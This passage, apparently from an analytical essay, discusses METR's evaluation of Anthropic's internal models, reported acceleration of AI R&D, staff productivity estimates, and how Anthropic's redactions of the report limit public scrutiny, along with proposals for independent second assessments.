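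METR's access clearly mattered, because the results for unreleased models made it untenable to argue that the pace had not changed apart from one sudden jump. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have argued this, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR also asked staff how much AI helped them. Those who used the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 shows how misleading it would be to estimate the company's rate of progress from people's productivity at their own tasks.

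Anthropic could redact any confidential information from METR's report, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its statement on the redactions, METR said it had been free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Because the public could not see this evidence, they could not try combining it differently and had to rely on METR's judgment far more than METR considered ideal.

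Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the information was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their research. That would increase the risks that worried METR. The concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with an overall judgment from METR in place of one from Anthropic.

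METR can at least make redaction less of a problem by telling readers how much the redactions matter. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said that, except where noted, companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. For a report like the one in November, Anthropic could also give a second group the same access and have it make its own estimate before seeing METR's. If the two estimates were far apart, the public would learn, without seeing the evidence, that it did not settle the matter.
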